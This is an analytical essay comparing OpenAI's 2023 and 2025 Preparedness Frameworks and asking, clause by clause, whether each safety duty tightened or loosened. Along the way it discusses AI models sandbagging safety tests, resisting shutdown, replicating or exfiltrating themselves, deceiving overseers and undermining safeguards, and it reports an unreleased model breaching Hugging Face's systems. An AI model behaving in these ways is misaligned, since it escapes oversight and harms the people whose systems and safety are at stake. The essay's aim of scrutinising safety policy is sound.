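# How OpenAI's safety obligations changed between its 2023 and 2025 Preparedness Frameworks

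## What are the two documents, and how can a change be judged tighter or looser?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities in an AI model oblige the company to run tests, add protections, hold back a release or stop work on the model. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (the "2023 framework") on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework*, Version 2 (the "2025 framework"), on 15 April 2025.

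Policies of this kind were new in 2023. That September ARC Evals, a testing organisation now named METR, outlined what it called a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to particular protections once its models reach particular levels of danger. ARC Evals had also helped OpenAI's rival Anthropic write such a policy, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes OpenAI's framework as similar in structure to these policies but with new vocabulary. OpenAI presented its approach as rigorous. "We really need to have science," its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

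### How OpenAI built each text

The 2023 framework is 27 pages long and has three parts. In the first part, OpenAI names four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning roughly a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research with little human help. OpenAI defines low, medium, high and critical levels of risk for each category. Another heading, "unknown unknowns", covers dangers that nobody had identified yet.

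Then comes the scorecard. OpenAI meant to score each model twice in every category, using the same tests. The pre-mitigation score described the model without safeguards, including versions that OpenAI had trained further to bring out the worst in them. The post-mitigation score described the model with its safeguards in place. (The specimen scorecard in the text has no real results in it, only placeholders such as "X% vs Y%".)

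In the last part, on governance, OpenAI set rules based on the scores. It could release a model only if the post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that score was high or lower. The pre-mitigation score determined how tightly the company had to guard the model against theft. In one of the two hypothetical scenarios that end the document, a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. OpenAI then can't release it until safeguards bring the score down to medium, and security staff have to keep it away from foreign disinformation groups, among others.

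OpenAI rebuilt most of its framework in 2025. The new version has 21 pages, with an introduction and sections on choosing which capabilities to watch, measuring them, safeguards, and governance and disclosure. Three appendices contain a change log, the decision-making rules and example safeguards. The 2025 framework reduces the four levels to two, High and Critical. A Tracked Category is now a capability area for which OpenAI sets thresholds and accepts duties. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Research Category is an area that OpenAI studies without setting a binding threshold. The five Research Categories include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

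The 2025 framework also dropped the paired scores. Before OpenAI releases a model the framework covers, it runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the model needs safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent severe harm by a malicious user or by the model itself. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, and the evidence that they work. SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard for release. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision under both frameworks.

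Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework, the marginal risk clause, has no counterpart in the 2023 framework. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Among other conditions, OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so.

Both texts are company policies that OpenAI describes as living documents, which it will revise. In May 2026 it added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Events that summer led to a larger revision. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development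 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) committed the company to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first Critical model. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

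### Seven questions about each provision

Opinions of the 2025 framework differed from the day it appeared. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a special purpose). He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), claimed "stronger requirements" for safeguards.

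These statements don't contradict each other. The framework holds dozens of separate duties, and OpenAI did not change them all in the same direction. A fair comparison has to go provision by provision, with the same questions each time:

1. What sets the duty off? It might be a test result, a forecast, a date in the calendar, or somebody's decision that the time has come.
2. Which models does it cover? Fine-tuned versions and models that only OpenAI's own staff use are the awkward cases.
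3. What must OpenAI do? Running one more test costs much less than delaying a release.
4. How strong is the verb? "Will" binds and "may" does not. "When available and feasible" binds only as far as OpenAI finds the thing feasible.
5. What would show that OpenAI had complied? A score or a published document can settle an argument. An opinion mostly can't.
6. Who decides?
7. Who outside the company can check? Possibly an auditor or a government, possibly anyone who reads the published results, possibly nobody.

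The answers lead to four labels, and some provisions get two. A duty has *tightened* if it binds OpenAI more than before, for instance because it starts earlier, covers more models or uses a firmer verb. It has *loosened* if it binds OpenAI less. It has become *vaguer* if it remains but depends more on judgement. It has *moved* if OpenAI took it out of the framework and put it in another document. Persuasion moved, and OpenAI now handles it partly through its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Moving a duty doesn't always weaken it, but it easily can, since the new document may have no thresholds and no SAG review.

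The fifth question is the hardest to answer for the 2025 framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared the two texts in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. If SAG approved a set of safeguards that an outside expert thought too weak, the expert would have no number to appeal to, and the two would be left disagreeing about what "sufficiently" means.

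The labels describe the frameworks' wording, which can differ from OpenAI's practice. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations. In the 2025 framework, it commits to outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants it, which is a loosening on paper. Stein-Perlman calls the new version "weaker but more honest" because, in his view, OpenAI had ignored the old commitment anyway. He may well be right about the practice. Still, a firm promise has some value even when the company breaks it, because critics can point to the breach. They have much less to point to when the promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The label here therefore stays "loosened", and what OpenAI did is treated as separate evidence.

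### A worked example: the definition of harm

Both texts define the harm they are about in their first footnote, and almost everything else depends on it.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| Harm to people | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people" |
| Economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
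| Existential risk | Expressly included | Not mentioned |

The 2025 wording is clearer because "thousands," though imprecise at the edges, plainly excludes forty deaths. The 2023 framework set no number for "many individuals," so readers could not use it to settle whether forty deaths were enough.

The 2025 wording is narrower than the 2023 wording. If a model made possible a poisoning that killed 400 people, OpenAI would have struggled to deny that the 2023 wording covered it. The 2025 wording would not cover it unless the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. "Grave injury" probably also covers less than "severe harm" did, since people can suffer severe harm without any injury, for example by losing their liberty.

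Dropping the words "existential risk" matters less than one might expect, because anything that killed most of humanity would far exceed the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The change might leave out outcomes that some writers count as existential even though few people die, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. But OpenAI still considers such outcomes, since the 2025 framework lists risks to "maintaining human control" among the dangers of Critical self-improvement.

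The footnote also serves a different purpose now, which may be the bigger change. In 2023 it described the document's focus. OpenAI presented its risk categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it included persuasion, although the high risk level for persuasion concerned swaying elections and did not mention deaths or dollar amounts. In the 2025 framework, severity is one of five criteria a capability must meet before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, and OpenAI gives the definition of severe harm as its reason for leaving persuasion out. The definition is also part of the release standard, which requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk of *severe harm*, so on a strict reading a plausible route to 400 deaths does not count against a release.

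The seven questions lead to the label "loosened", although the new definition is clearer. The trigger is narrower because fewer capabilities can lead to harm on the required scale, so fewer models come under the duties. What OpenAI must do once a duty applies stays the same, except that the safeguards now have a smaller set of harms to prevent. The question of whether the wording is "will" or "may" doesn't apply to a definition. Compliance is easier to judge, because a threat model (OpenAI's account of how a capability could lead to harm) either ends in thousands of casualties or it doesn't. SAG approves the threat models. Outsiders can read the definition, but they can check the reasoning only in part, because the threat models are not on the list of things OpenAI undertakes to publish.

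In the 2025 footnote, OpenAI says it set "a high bar" so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. OpenAI may also have meant thousands by "many" all along. The figure beside it in 2023, hundreds of billions of dollars, suggests that the company was already thinking of very large events, in which case the 2025 footnote only made the intention explicit. The wording can't settle this, but outsiders can hold OpenAI only to its written definition, which covers fewer events in 2025.

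### The change log

OpenAI describes its revisions in a twelve-item list in Appendix A of the 2025 framework. It introduces the list with "Key changes include", so it does not claim the list is complete.

Four of the twelve items in the 2025 framework's change log open with the word "clarify", and most of the others open with verbs such as "define", "introduce", "provide" and "establish". Only the tenth, "Deprioritize safety drills", opens by admitting a reduction. The drills were emergency rehearsals, which the 2023 framework recommended at least once a year. Other reductions appear under milder verbs. For example, the item that begins "Update the Tracked Categories" records that persuasion has left the framework and that nuclear and radiological capabilities are now only a Research Category. OpenAI is unusually frank in one place, where it calls its 2023 method of rerunning the capability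 tests on the safeguarded model "flawed".

The log omits the new definition of harm. It lists "severe" as one of the five criteria for a Tracked Category, but does not show that the threshold for harm to people now has a number, which the old one lacked. The log also omits the removal of the "unknown unknowns" heading. That omission may be harmless, since Stein-Perlman was glad to see the heading go and thought it had never made sense. Omitting the harm definition is more serious because many other provisions depend on it.

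Both texts are public, so none of this amounts to concealment. But few people will compare them, and most readers will rely on the log to learn what changed. For each provision compared below, it therefore matters whether OpenAI listed the change there.

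## Which dangerous capabilities still trigger a duty, and at what level?

In both frameworks, most duties apply once a model reaches a set level in a capability that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI can therefore loosen the policy without changing the duties, by tracking fewer capabilities or raising the levels, and it can tighten the policy by doing the reverse. In 2025 it loosened the policy in some ways and tightened it in others. The change log lists the categories that OpenAI added and removed, but not its rewording of the thresholds in the categories it kept.

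### Five criteria for tracking a capability

In 2023 OpenAI sorted dangers into four categories, partly for convenience. It wanted a short list, and separate categories let it give each danger its own specialists, tests and safeguards. It did not write down a standard for deciding which dangers belonged on the list.

The 2025 framework has such a standard, which OpenAI based in part on a framework from Meta. OpenAI now tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

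1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in severe harm, as the framework's first footnote defines it.
4. Net new: with the tools of 2021 or so, and without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same outcome at that scale or cost.
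5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or they have no feasible way to remedy it.

The five criteria make OpenAI's choices easier to challenge, because anyone who thinks the company has overlooked a danger can try to show that it meets them. "Measurable" is the awkward criterion because it concerns the state of testing, not the size of the danger. A capability could meet the other four and still be excluded because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI was close to that position with every category in 2023, when it called its own thresholds "speculative" but set them anyway.

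The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), objected that a policy guarding only against dangers its writers can describe in detail is "doomed", especially against systems that may be more capable than those writers. The objection is strongest for autonomy, which OpenAI accepts is a danger but doesn't yet know how to measure.

### Two levels instead of four

The 2025 framework also defines High and Critical in general terms. A High capability significantly increases "existing risk vectors", the ways severe harm could already happen. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. In 2023, OpenAI described low as not yet a significant problem and critical as the highest level of concern, and left the rest to the individual categories.

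OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because, it wrote, they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is mostly right about triggers, since a model that rose from Low to Medium triggered no new duty. But in 2023 Medium was also the highest level at which a model could be released, a limit that the "sufficiently minimize" standard replaced.

Mowshowitz accepted much of the case for dropping the Low and Medium levels, since any decent model would reach Medium by 2025 and everybody had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. He was still sad to see them go, because four levels made a scale. With 1 for Low and 4 for Critical, he had guessed that GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, was at about 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. With only two levels, a reader learns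 that a model is below High, but not how far below. OpenAI still publishes test results, but readers have to work out for themselves what a rising score means.

### Biology and chemistry

The 2023 category, CBRN for short, also took in radiological and nuclear threats. For biology and chemistry, the clauses line up as follows. ("Threat" here means a weapon or an agent, such as a pathogen, that could serve as one.)

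| Clause | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | When the duty starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: novices | Someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, can create a threat | Someone with a basic technical background can create a known threat; the comparison is with 2021 tools | Earlier, because of the baseline |
| High: experts | An expert can develop a novel threat | No clause | Later |
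| Critical: experts | An expert can develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat | Same | No change |
| Critical: anyone | Anyone at all can create a known threat | No clause | Later |
| Critical: automation | Connected to equipment, the model makes a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human help | Same, for biological threats only | No change for biology, later for chemistry |

The 2021 baseline is the only change here that makes a duty apply sooner. In 2023 a model reached High if it gave a novice "meaningfully improved assistance", but OpenAI didn't specify what the help had to improve on, although the description of Low mentioned existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. By 2025 existing resources included chatbots, so a company could have argued that its new model was only slightly more helpful than the last one.

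The 2025 wording requires comparing each model with the tools available in 2021, and it assumes a novice with unlimited access to those tools, so the baseline stays fixed as models improve. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of making a certain agent with 2021 tools, and three successive models raise that chance to 10%, 15% and 20%. The third model's figure is only five points above the second's, but it is four times the 2021 figure.

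The other changes go the opposite way. The loss of the "anyone" clause from Critical is the less serious one, because a model that can guide a complete beginner can also guide a biology student, and so it still reaches High. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Mowshowitz had already doubted that the two cases differed much. He guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course in six months with the help of GPT-4 and a textbook, and he wanted both cases at the same level. OpenAI put both at the lower level, so if a model can help anyone make a known weapon, OpenAI must now safeguard its release but no longer has to restrict its development.

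Losing the expert clause from High matters more. In 2023 OpenAI explained that helping an expert create a weak new threat was "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. Without that early warning, a model that helps experts invent new agents triggers no duty until the agents are highly dangerous, when the model is already Critical. The general definitions probably explain the gap. A weak novel agent isn't an existing danger, so it doesn't fit High, and it isn't severe enough for Critical.

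The 2025 automation clause covers only biological threats. Under the 2023 wording, a model that could run a laboratory and synthesise a regulated chemical weapon by itself was also Critical. OpenAI says that biological agents are potentially more severe than chemical ones and that it will use its biological tests as indicators for the whole category. A chemical system of this kind would often still reach High if a novice could operate it.

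Mowshowitz judged in 2025 that OpenAI had "strengthened" these thresholds and that they made more sense. The claim that they make more sense is fair, but only the baseline is worded more strictly. Two clauses were removed, and another now covers less. The change in this category is therefore mixed, with thresholds tightened for novices but loosened for experts and for automated chemistry.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

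Nuclear and radiological weapons had the same thresholds as biological ones in the 2023 framework and have none in the 2025 framework. OpenAI made them a Research Category, reasoning that a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, that physical barriers such as getting fissile material are high, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It says it still trains its models to refuse requests about building such weapons and tests whether they do.

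Those reasons are good ones for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI says little about radiological weapons, except that its nuclear work informs its radiological work and that nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe. In 2023, it had already written that biological and chemical threats needed drastic action especially because their materials were easier to get, but it still tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

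Few people seem to mind the change. Mowshowitz thinks biology is by far the largest of the four dangers and said he could accept the change, though he was surprised that OpenAI and the government hadn't yet found a way to run classified tests. The duty has still loosened, because no threshold in the 2025 framework would prevent the release of a model that gave real help with a radiological device.

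### Cybersecurity

An exploit is a way to use a software flaw to break into a system, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. "Hardened" targets are well-protected systems.

| Clause | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | When the duty starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: exploits | Finds and demonstrates "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Mostly earlier |
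| High: operations | Given a detailed strategy, carries out attacks involving such exploits without human help | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Mostly earlier |
| High: other routes | No clause | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" in some other way | Earlier |
| Critical: exploits | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Earlier |
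| Critical: strategy | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Same | No change |

The biggest change is in the exploits clause of the Critical cybersecurity threshold. No model could realistically meet the 2023 wording, because failing on one obscure program would have kept it below the threshold. In 2023, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to change "all software projects" to a majority or a substantial percentage of them, and the 2025 text does roughly that. He seems not to have noticed, since his 2025 review calls the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged". In its log, OpenAI doesn't claim credit for the change either, and the risk description in the 2025 table still refers to exploits "for all software".

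On most readings, a model also reaches High earlier under the 2025 framework. In 2023 OpenAI had in mind exploits such as breaking into an iPhone without a single click, and it deliberately excluded weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply. The 2025 term "operationally relevant" covers a much wider range, and "reasonably hardened" is an easier standard to meet than "hardened". In two respects, though, a model could reach High later. The new wording requires exploitation where a demonstration used to be enough, and the model must remove a bottleneck to attacks at scale. A model that could carry out superb attacks at enormous cost might not count as High now, although it would have in 2023.

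In his 2023 review, Mowshowitz imagined a future model that helps many people with ordinary skill carry out high-value attacks, but only with repeated human input along the way. The 2023 wording would have kept this model out of High because it couldn't do the work "without human intervention". It would have been Medium, the level for models that made a skilled attacker more than, say, twice as fast. Under the 2025 wording it may well reach High, because a shortage of skilled people is a bottleneck and the model removes it. The 2025 text introduces automation with "including", so automation appears to be an example, not a requirement.

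This is plausible but not certain, because the 2025 framework doesn't specify what counts as a bottleneck or how much of it a model must remove. The cybersecurity thresholds have tightened at both High and Critical, but the High threshold has also become vaguer. In 2025, Mowshowitz still worried that the High threshold was too high and that models would move quickly from High to Critical.

### Model autonomy, now three separate things

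OpenAI split its model autonomy category in 2025. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became Research Categories.

| Clause | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | When the duty starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI research | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase, amounting to a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Probably later |
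| Critical: AI research | Conducts AI research "fully autonomously" | Is a "superhuman" research scientist, or brings a generational gain in one fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Mostly later |
| Critical: replication | Survives, pays its way and copies itself with minimal instruction | Research Category | No threshold |
| Critical: self-exfiltration | Can steal itself, that is, copy itself out past the security then in force | No clause | No threshold of its own |

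OpenAI's 2023 example of High was a change to its own code that trained a new model on very varied data and made it better at editing code. One such success would have been enough if the model could repeat it. The 2025 threshold concerns the effect on a whole research staff and probably takes longer to reach. The two aren't strictly comparable, though. Mowshowitz points out that helping someone as much as an assistant would is easier than being able to do the assistant's job. A model could save every researcher hours a day on small tasks without ever completing an open-ended project.

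He also wondered about the 2024 starting date. He thought that if OpenAI had compared its researchers with those of 2021, it would already have been very close to High in April 2025. OpenAI chose 2021 for biology. Starting from 2024 here excludes any speed-up AI had already given OpenAI's researchers by then, and the framework doesn't explain the choice.

A High rating also triggers lighter duties in the 2025 framework. In 2023, a High score for autonomy blocked release until safeguards lowered the score. The 2025 table lists only security controls for High self-improvement.

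The Critical threshold changed from "fully autonomously" to "superhuman". OpenAI's 2023 example was a model that finds and validates, on its own, a way to get the same result from half the computing power. Plenty of human researchers have done something comparable, so the model didn't need to outperform them. The 2025 threshold begins with "fully automated AI R&D", which resembles the old wording, but OpenAI defines the phrase by two indicators, and a system as good as a competent human scientist satisfies neither at first.

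It might eventually satisfy the second one, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and the speed-up must last for "several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through three generations, or about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could say that the threshold had been met. Mowshowitz estimated three generations, or more likely at least four, because each new model would help to build the next. He later learned that OpenAI means this indicator as a backstop. He wrote that if it is ever the one that trips, it will be "way too late".

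In one respect the lagging indicator covers more than the old clause, because, read literally, it depends on speed whether or not people took part. If researchers directed the model at every step and still worked five times as fast for months, the model would be Critical under the 2025 framework but not under the 2023 one. In most other cases a model now reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement later, so the standard is looser.

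The loosening is clearer for replication and self-exfiltration. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model able to do either would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. In 2025, it wrote that the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a report from the same week on RepliBench, a new set of tests that he thought showed models were close to replicating on their own. He proposed restoring the 2023 sentence as the Critical threshold and setting the High threshold at the same ability with explicit human instructions.

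The new definition of replication is also narrower. In 2023 a model only had to copy itself and pay its way. The 2025 definition includes resisting shutdown and committing crimes that together amount to severe harm. It excludes cases in which the model uses capabilities from the Tracked Categories, which on a plain reading leaves out a model that hacks into servers to copy itself. (Mowshowitz read it that way at first and reports that someone assured him OpenAI didn't mean it.)

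Self-exfiltration has partly moved to cybersecurity. A model that could break through OpenAI's defences would probably also reach High there, and OpenAI lists attacks on its own infrastructure among the risks of Critical cyber capability. The 2023 clause, however, referred to whatever security OpenAI had in place at the time, so a model could become Critical if OpenAI's defences were poor and stop being Critical if they improved. Measuring a model's capability against OpenAI's current defences is sensible if the worry is escape, but no threshold in the 2025 framework does this.

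### Persuasion

Persuasion was the only 2023 category that OpenAI removed entirely from the framework. OpenAI had set its levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost. Low meant a poor article, and Medium meant a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. High meant "a country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. Critical meant a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

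OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general, according to a tweet quoted in The Decoder's report on the 2023 framework. Mowshowitz found the framework's persuasion levels "far too vague" in 2023 and asked how many people a model had to persuade, of what, and under what conditions.

Besides politics, the persuasion category covered OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or secrets). The specimen scorecard included tests of whether a model could talk OpenAI's own employees into copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a new location, or into running code with a hidden back door. These tests concern loss of control as much as propaganda. The 2025 framework covers some of this in two Research Categories, neither of which has a threshold.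 Long-range autonomy includes social engineering, and undermining safeguards includes deception.

OpenAI gave three reasons for removing persuasion. First, its Model Spec already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and the company investigates misuse such as influence operations. Second, it thinks many of the problems need solutions from society, such as technical standards that show where an image or video came from. Third, persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", since the framework covers only severe harm as the footnote defines it. This change counts as both "moved" and "loosened" because most of the work now happens after release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion risk before releasing a model and would instead watch how people used it.

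Their Fortune article also collected reactions. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping a risk just as their systems approached it. But a safety researcher who spoke anonymously and doesn't work for OpenAI found it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn added that persuasion isn't always harmful, citing research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

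The anonymous researcher has a fair point about High persuasion. An effect on an election is serious, but it is hard to say when it is as bad as thousands of deaths, and OpenAI would learn little about it from a laboratory test before release. Radsch's examples also concern harms that OpenAI deliberately left out of its 2025 definition. If she is right, the definition needs to change.

Mowshowitz objects to excluding persuasion at the Critical level because society can't prepare for a system that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and OpenAI's reasons don't answer this objection. He could find only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because propaganda works slowly and people can in principle change their minds back. But people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the harm, and a model this persuasive could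 convince its overseers that it lacked the ability. He thinks the trouble starts well below the Critical level.

He seems to have passed over the severity criterion, which is the one OpenAI points to. That doesn't rescue OpenAI's position, though. It is difficult to see how a weapon for controlling nation-states could fail to threaten thousands of lives, and OpenAI hasn't said that its 2023 description was wrong. The better defence would be that nobody can yet measure such an ability or has shown that it is plausible. In that case persuasion looks like an obvious Research Category, and OpenAI didn't make it one. (In its Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 OpenAI did come back to harmful manipulation, under separate rules.)

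### Dangers with no threshold

The 2023 framework covered dangers that OpenAI couldn't yet define well under the heading "unknown unknowns", which had its own row on the scorecard. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, had to keep looking for new categories and make the case for adding them, and OpenAI promised to assess "continually" whether new categories were needed. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and no team is assigned to search for new ones.

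Mowshowitz thinks this defeats the purpose. The old heading treated unknown dangers as a risk in themselves, while the new text lets OpenAI wait until somebody has identified them. But OpenAI never defined levels for unknown unknowns, so it is unclear what could have raised their scorecard rating from Low to High. The change loosened OpenAI's obligations by dropping a duty to search for unidentified dangers, but it removed no working trigger.

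For each of the five Research Categories in the 2025 framework, OpenAI says that it "will" develop the threat models, work on ways to measure the capability and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". Those are firm promises, apart from the last, but they are promises to do research. A second column in the table is headed "Potential response", and it contains what OpenAI might do about a model:

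- For long-range autonomy, it would require a safeguards report on misalignment (the danger that the model itself acts against people's intentions) if the model is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category.
- For sandbagging, it would find tests that overcome the deception, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.
- For replication, it would turn the category into a Tracked Category.
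- For undermining safeguards, it would require its case for the safeguards to hold up against the behaviour, again only if the model is already High or Critical elsewhere.
- For nuclear and radiological threats, it would increase safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The word "potential" leaves OpenAI free to take none of these responses. Even if it takes all of them, the responses for autonomy and for undermining safeguards add a requirement to models that have already crossed a threshold, so they don't apply to a model that hasn't. The response for replication is the weakest. If OpenAI found a model that could replicate and resist shutdown, the listed response is to amend the framework, and the model would trigger no duty until OpenAI had written the thresholds.

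Mowshowitz accepts that some of these abilities are hard to measure, but he still wants OpenAI to define High and Critical for them and to judge cautiously until better tests exist. He is harshest about undermining safeguards. If a dangerous model is actively working against its safeguards, he sees no reason to consider releasing it, while OpenAI's response is to strengthen the safeguards. The thresholds he proposes would rest on impressions, which makes them easy to dispute and bend, but OpenAI was willing to accept that drawback in its 2023 framework.

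The Research Categories also add commitments. Sandbagging didn't appear in the 2023 framework, and deception of a model's overseers appeared mainly as a kind of persuasion. OpenAI now promises to research both.

### Two invented models

A model could be an exceptionally good research chemist but unremarkable at everything else. It could help a trained toxicologist develop a new poison, though not a very dangerous one. It would give a beginner no more useful help than the tools of 2021 did.

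Under the 2023 framework this model is High, because it enables an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI has to protect it against theft and can't release it until safeguards bring its score down to Medium, which restricting access to trusted laboratories might achieve. Under the 2025 framework the model isn't High, because it doesn't help novices, and it isn't Critical, because the poison isn't highly dangerous. OpenAI doesn't have to add safeguards and can release the model under its ordinary usage policies. If the next version can help the same toxicologist produce something on the scale of the worst biological agents, it becomes Critical without ever having been High. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, so an accurate forecast could replace the warning that a High rating would have given. If OpenAI fails to foresee the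 change, it would have a Critical model without an earlier rating having required it to prepare.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in software and, without human help, write working exploits, from minor to severe, for many of the well-protected systems that run power grids, hospitals and banks. It fails on much other software, and it can't plan a campaign from a general goal, so a person has to choose the targets and the strategy.

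Under the 2023 framework, this model would have been High, because it doesn't cover "all software projects" or devise its own strategies, and so meets neither Critical clause. OpenAI would have had to keep it secure and hold back its release until safeguards brought the risk to Medium, but it could have continued developing it. Under the 2025 framework, the same model is Critical, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A real case arose in September 2026, when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for its ability to exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". That ability meets the 2025 clause but would not have met the 2023 one.

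## When must a model be tested, and how hard?

A threshold has no effect until OpenAI tests a model against it. If the company tested late, skipped some models or tested too lightly, it could miss a High model for a long time, however it defined High. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test often, using copies of each model that it had deliberately made more dangerous. In 2025 it promised to test before release, using methods matched to what an attacker could do with the released product.

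### Testing during training

The 2023 framework committed OpenAI to running its evaluations "continually", meaning as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in a model's capability, "including before, during, and after training". It required new tests whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets the same result from half as many chips, using it on all the original chips doubles effective compute.

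The 2023 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to test a model each time its effective compute more than doubled. If a new model used ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI would have had to stop and test about three times during training, at just over two, four and eight times the old figure. In his 2023 review, Mowshowitz called this rule "great" and compared it with Anthropic's, which required a test only at every fourfold increase and so would have led to one test in the same run.

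The 2025 framework contains neither trigger. It requires tests before deployment for every model it covers. During development, OpenAI will test only "if justified by our forecasts and threat models", and will then "select an appropriate checkpoint" (a saved copy of a model partway through training). The section on testing scope sets these terms, although the introduction, which is a summary, says without conditions that OpenAI measures its models "before we deploy our models and during development".

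The 2023 schedule checked OpenAI's forecasts because it required tests whether or not anyone expected a dangerous ability, whereas under the 2025 rule OpenAI tests a model partway through training only if it already expects one. If a model unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability during training, OpenAI might not find out until it prepared the release. The delay matters for duties that apply earlier, such as protecting the model from theft and halting development at Critical. It wouldn't endanger the public directly, since OpenAI would still test the model before anyone outside could use it.

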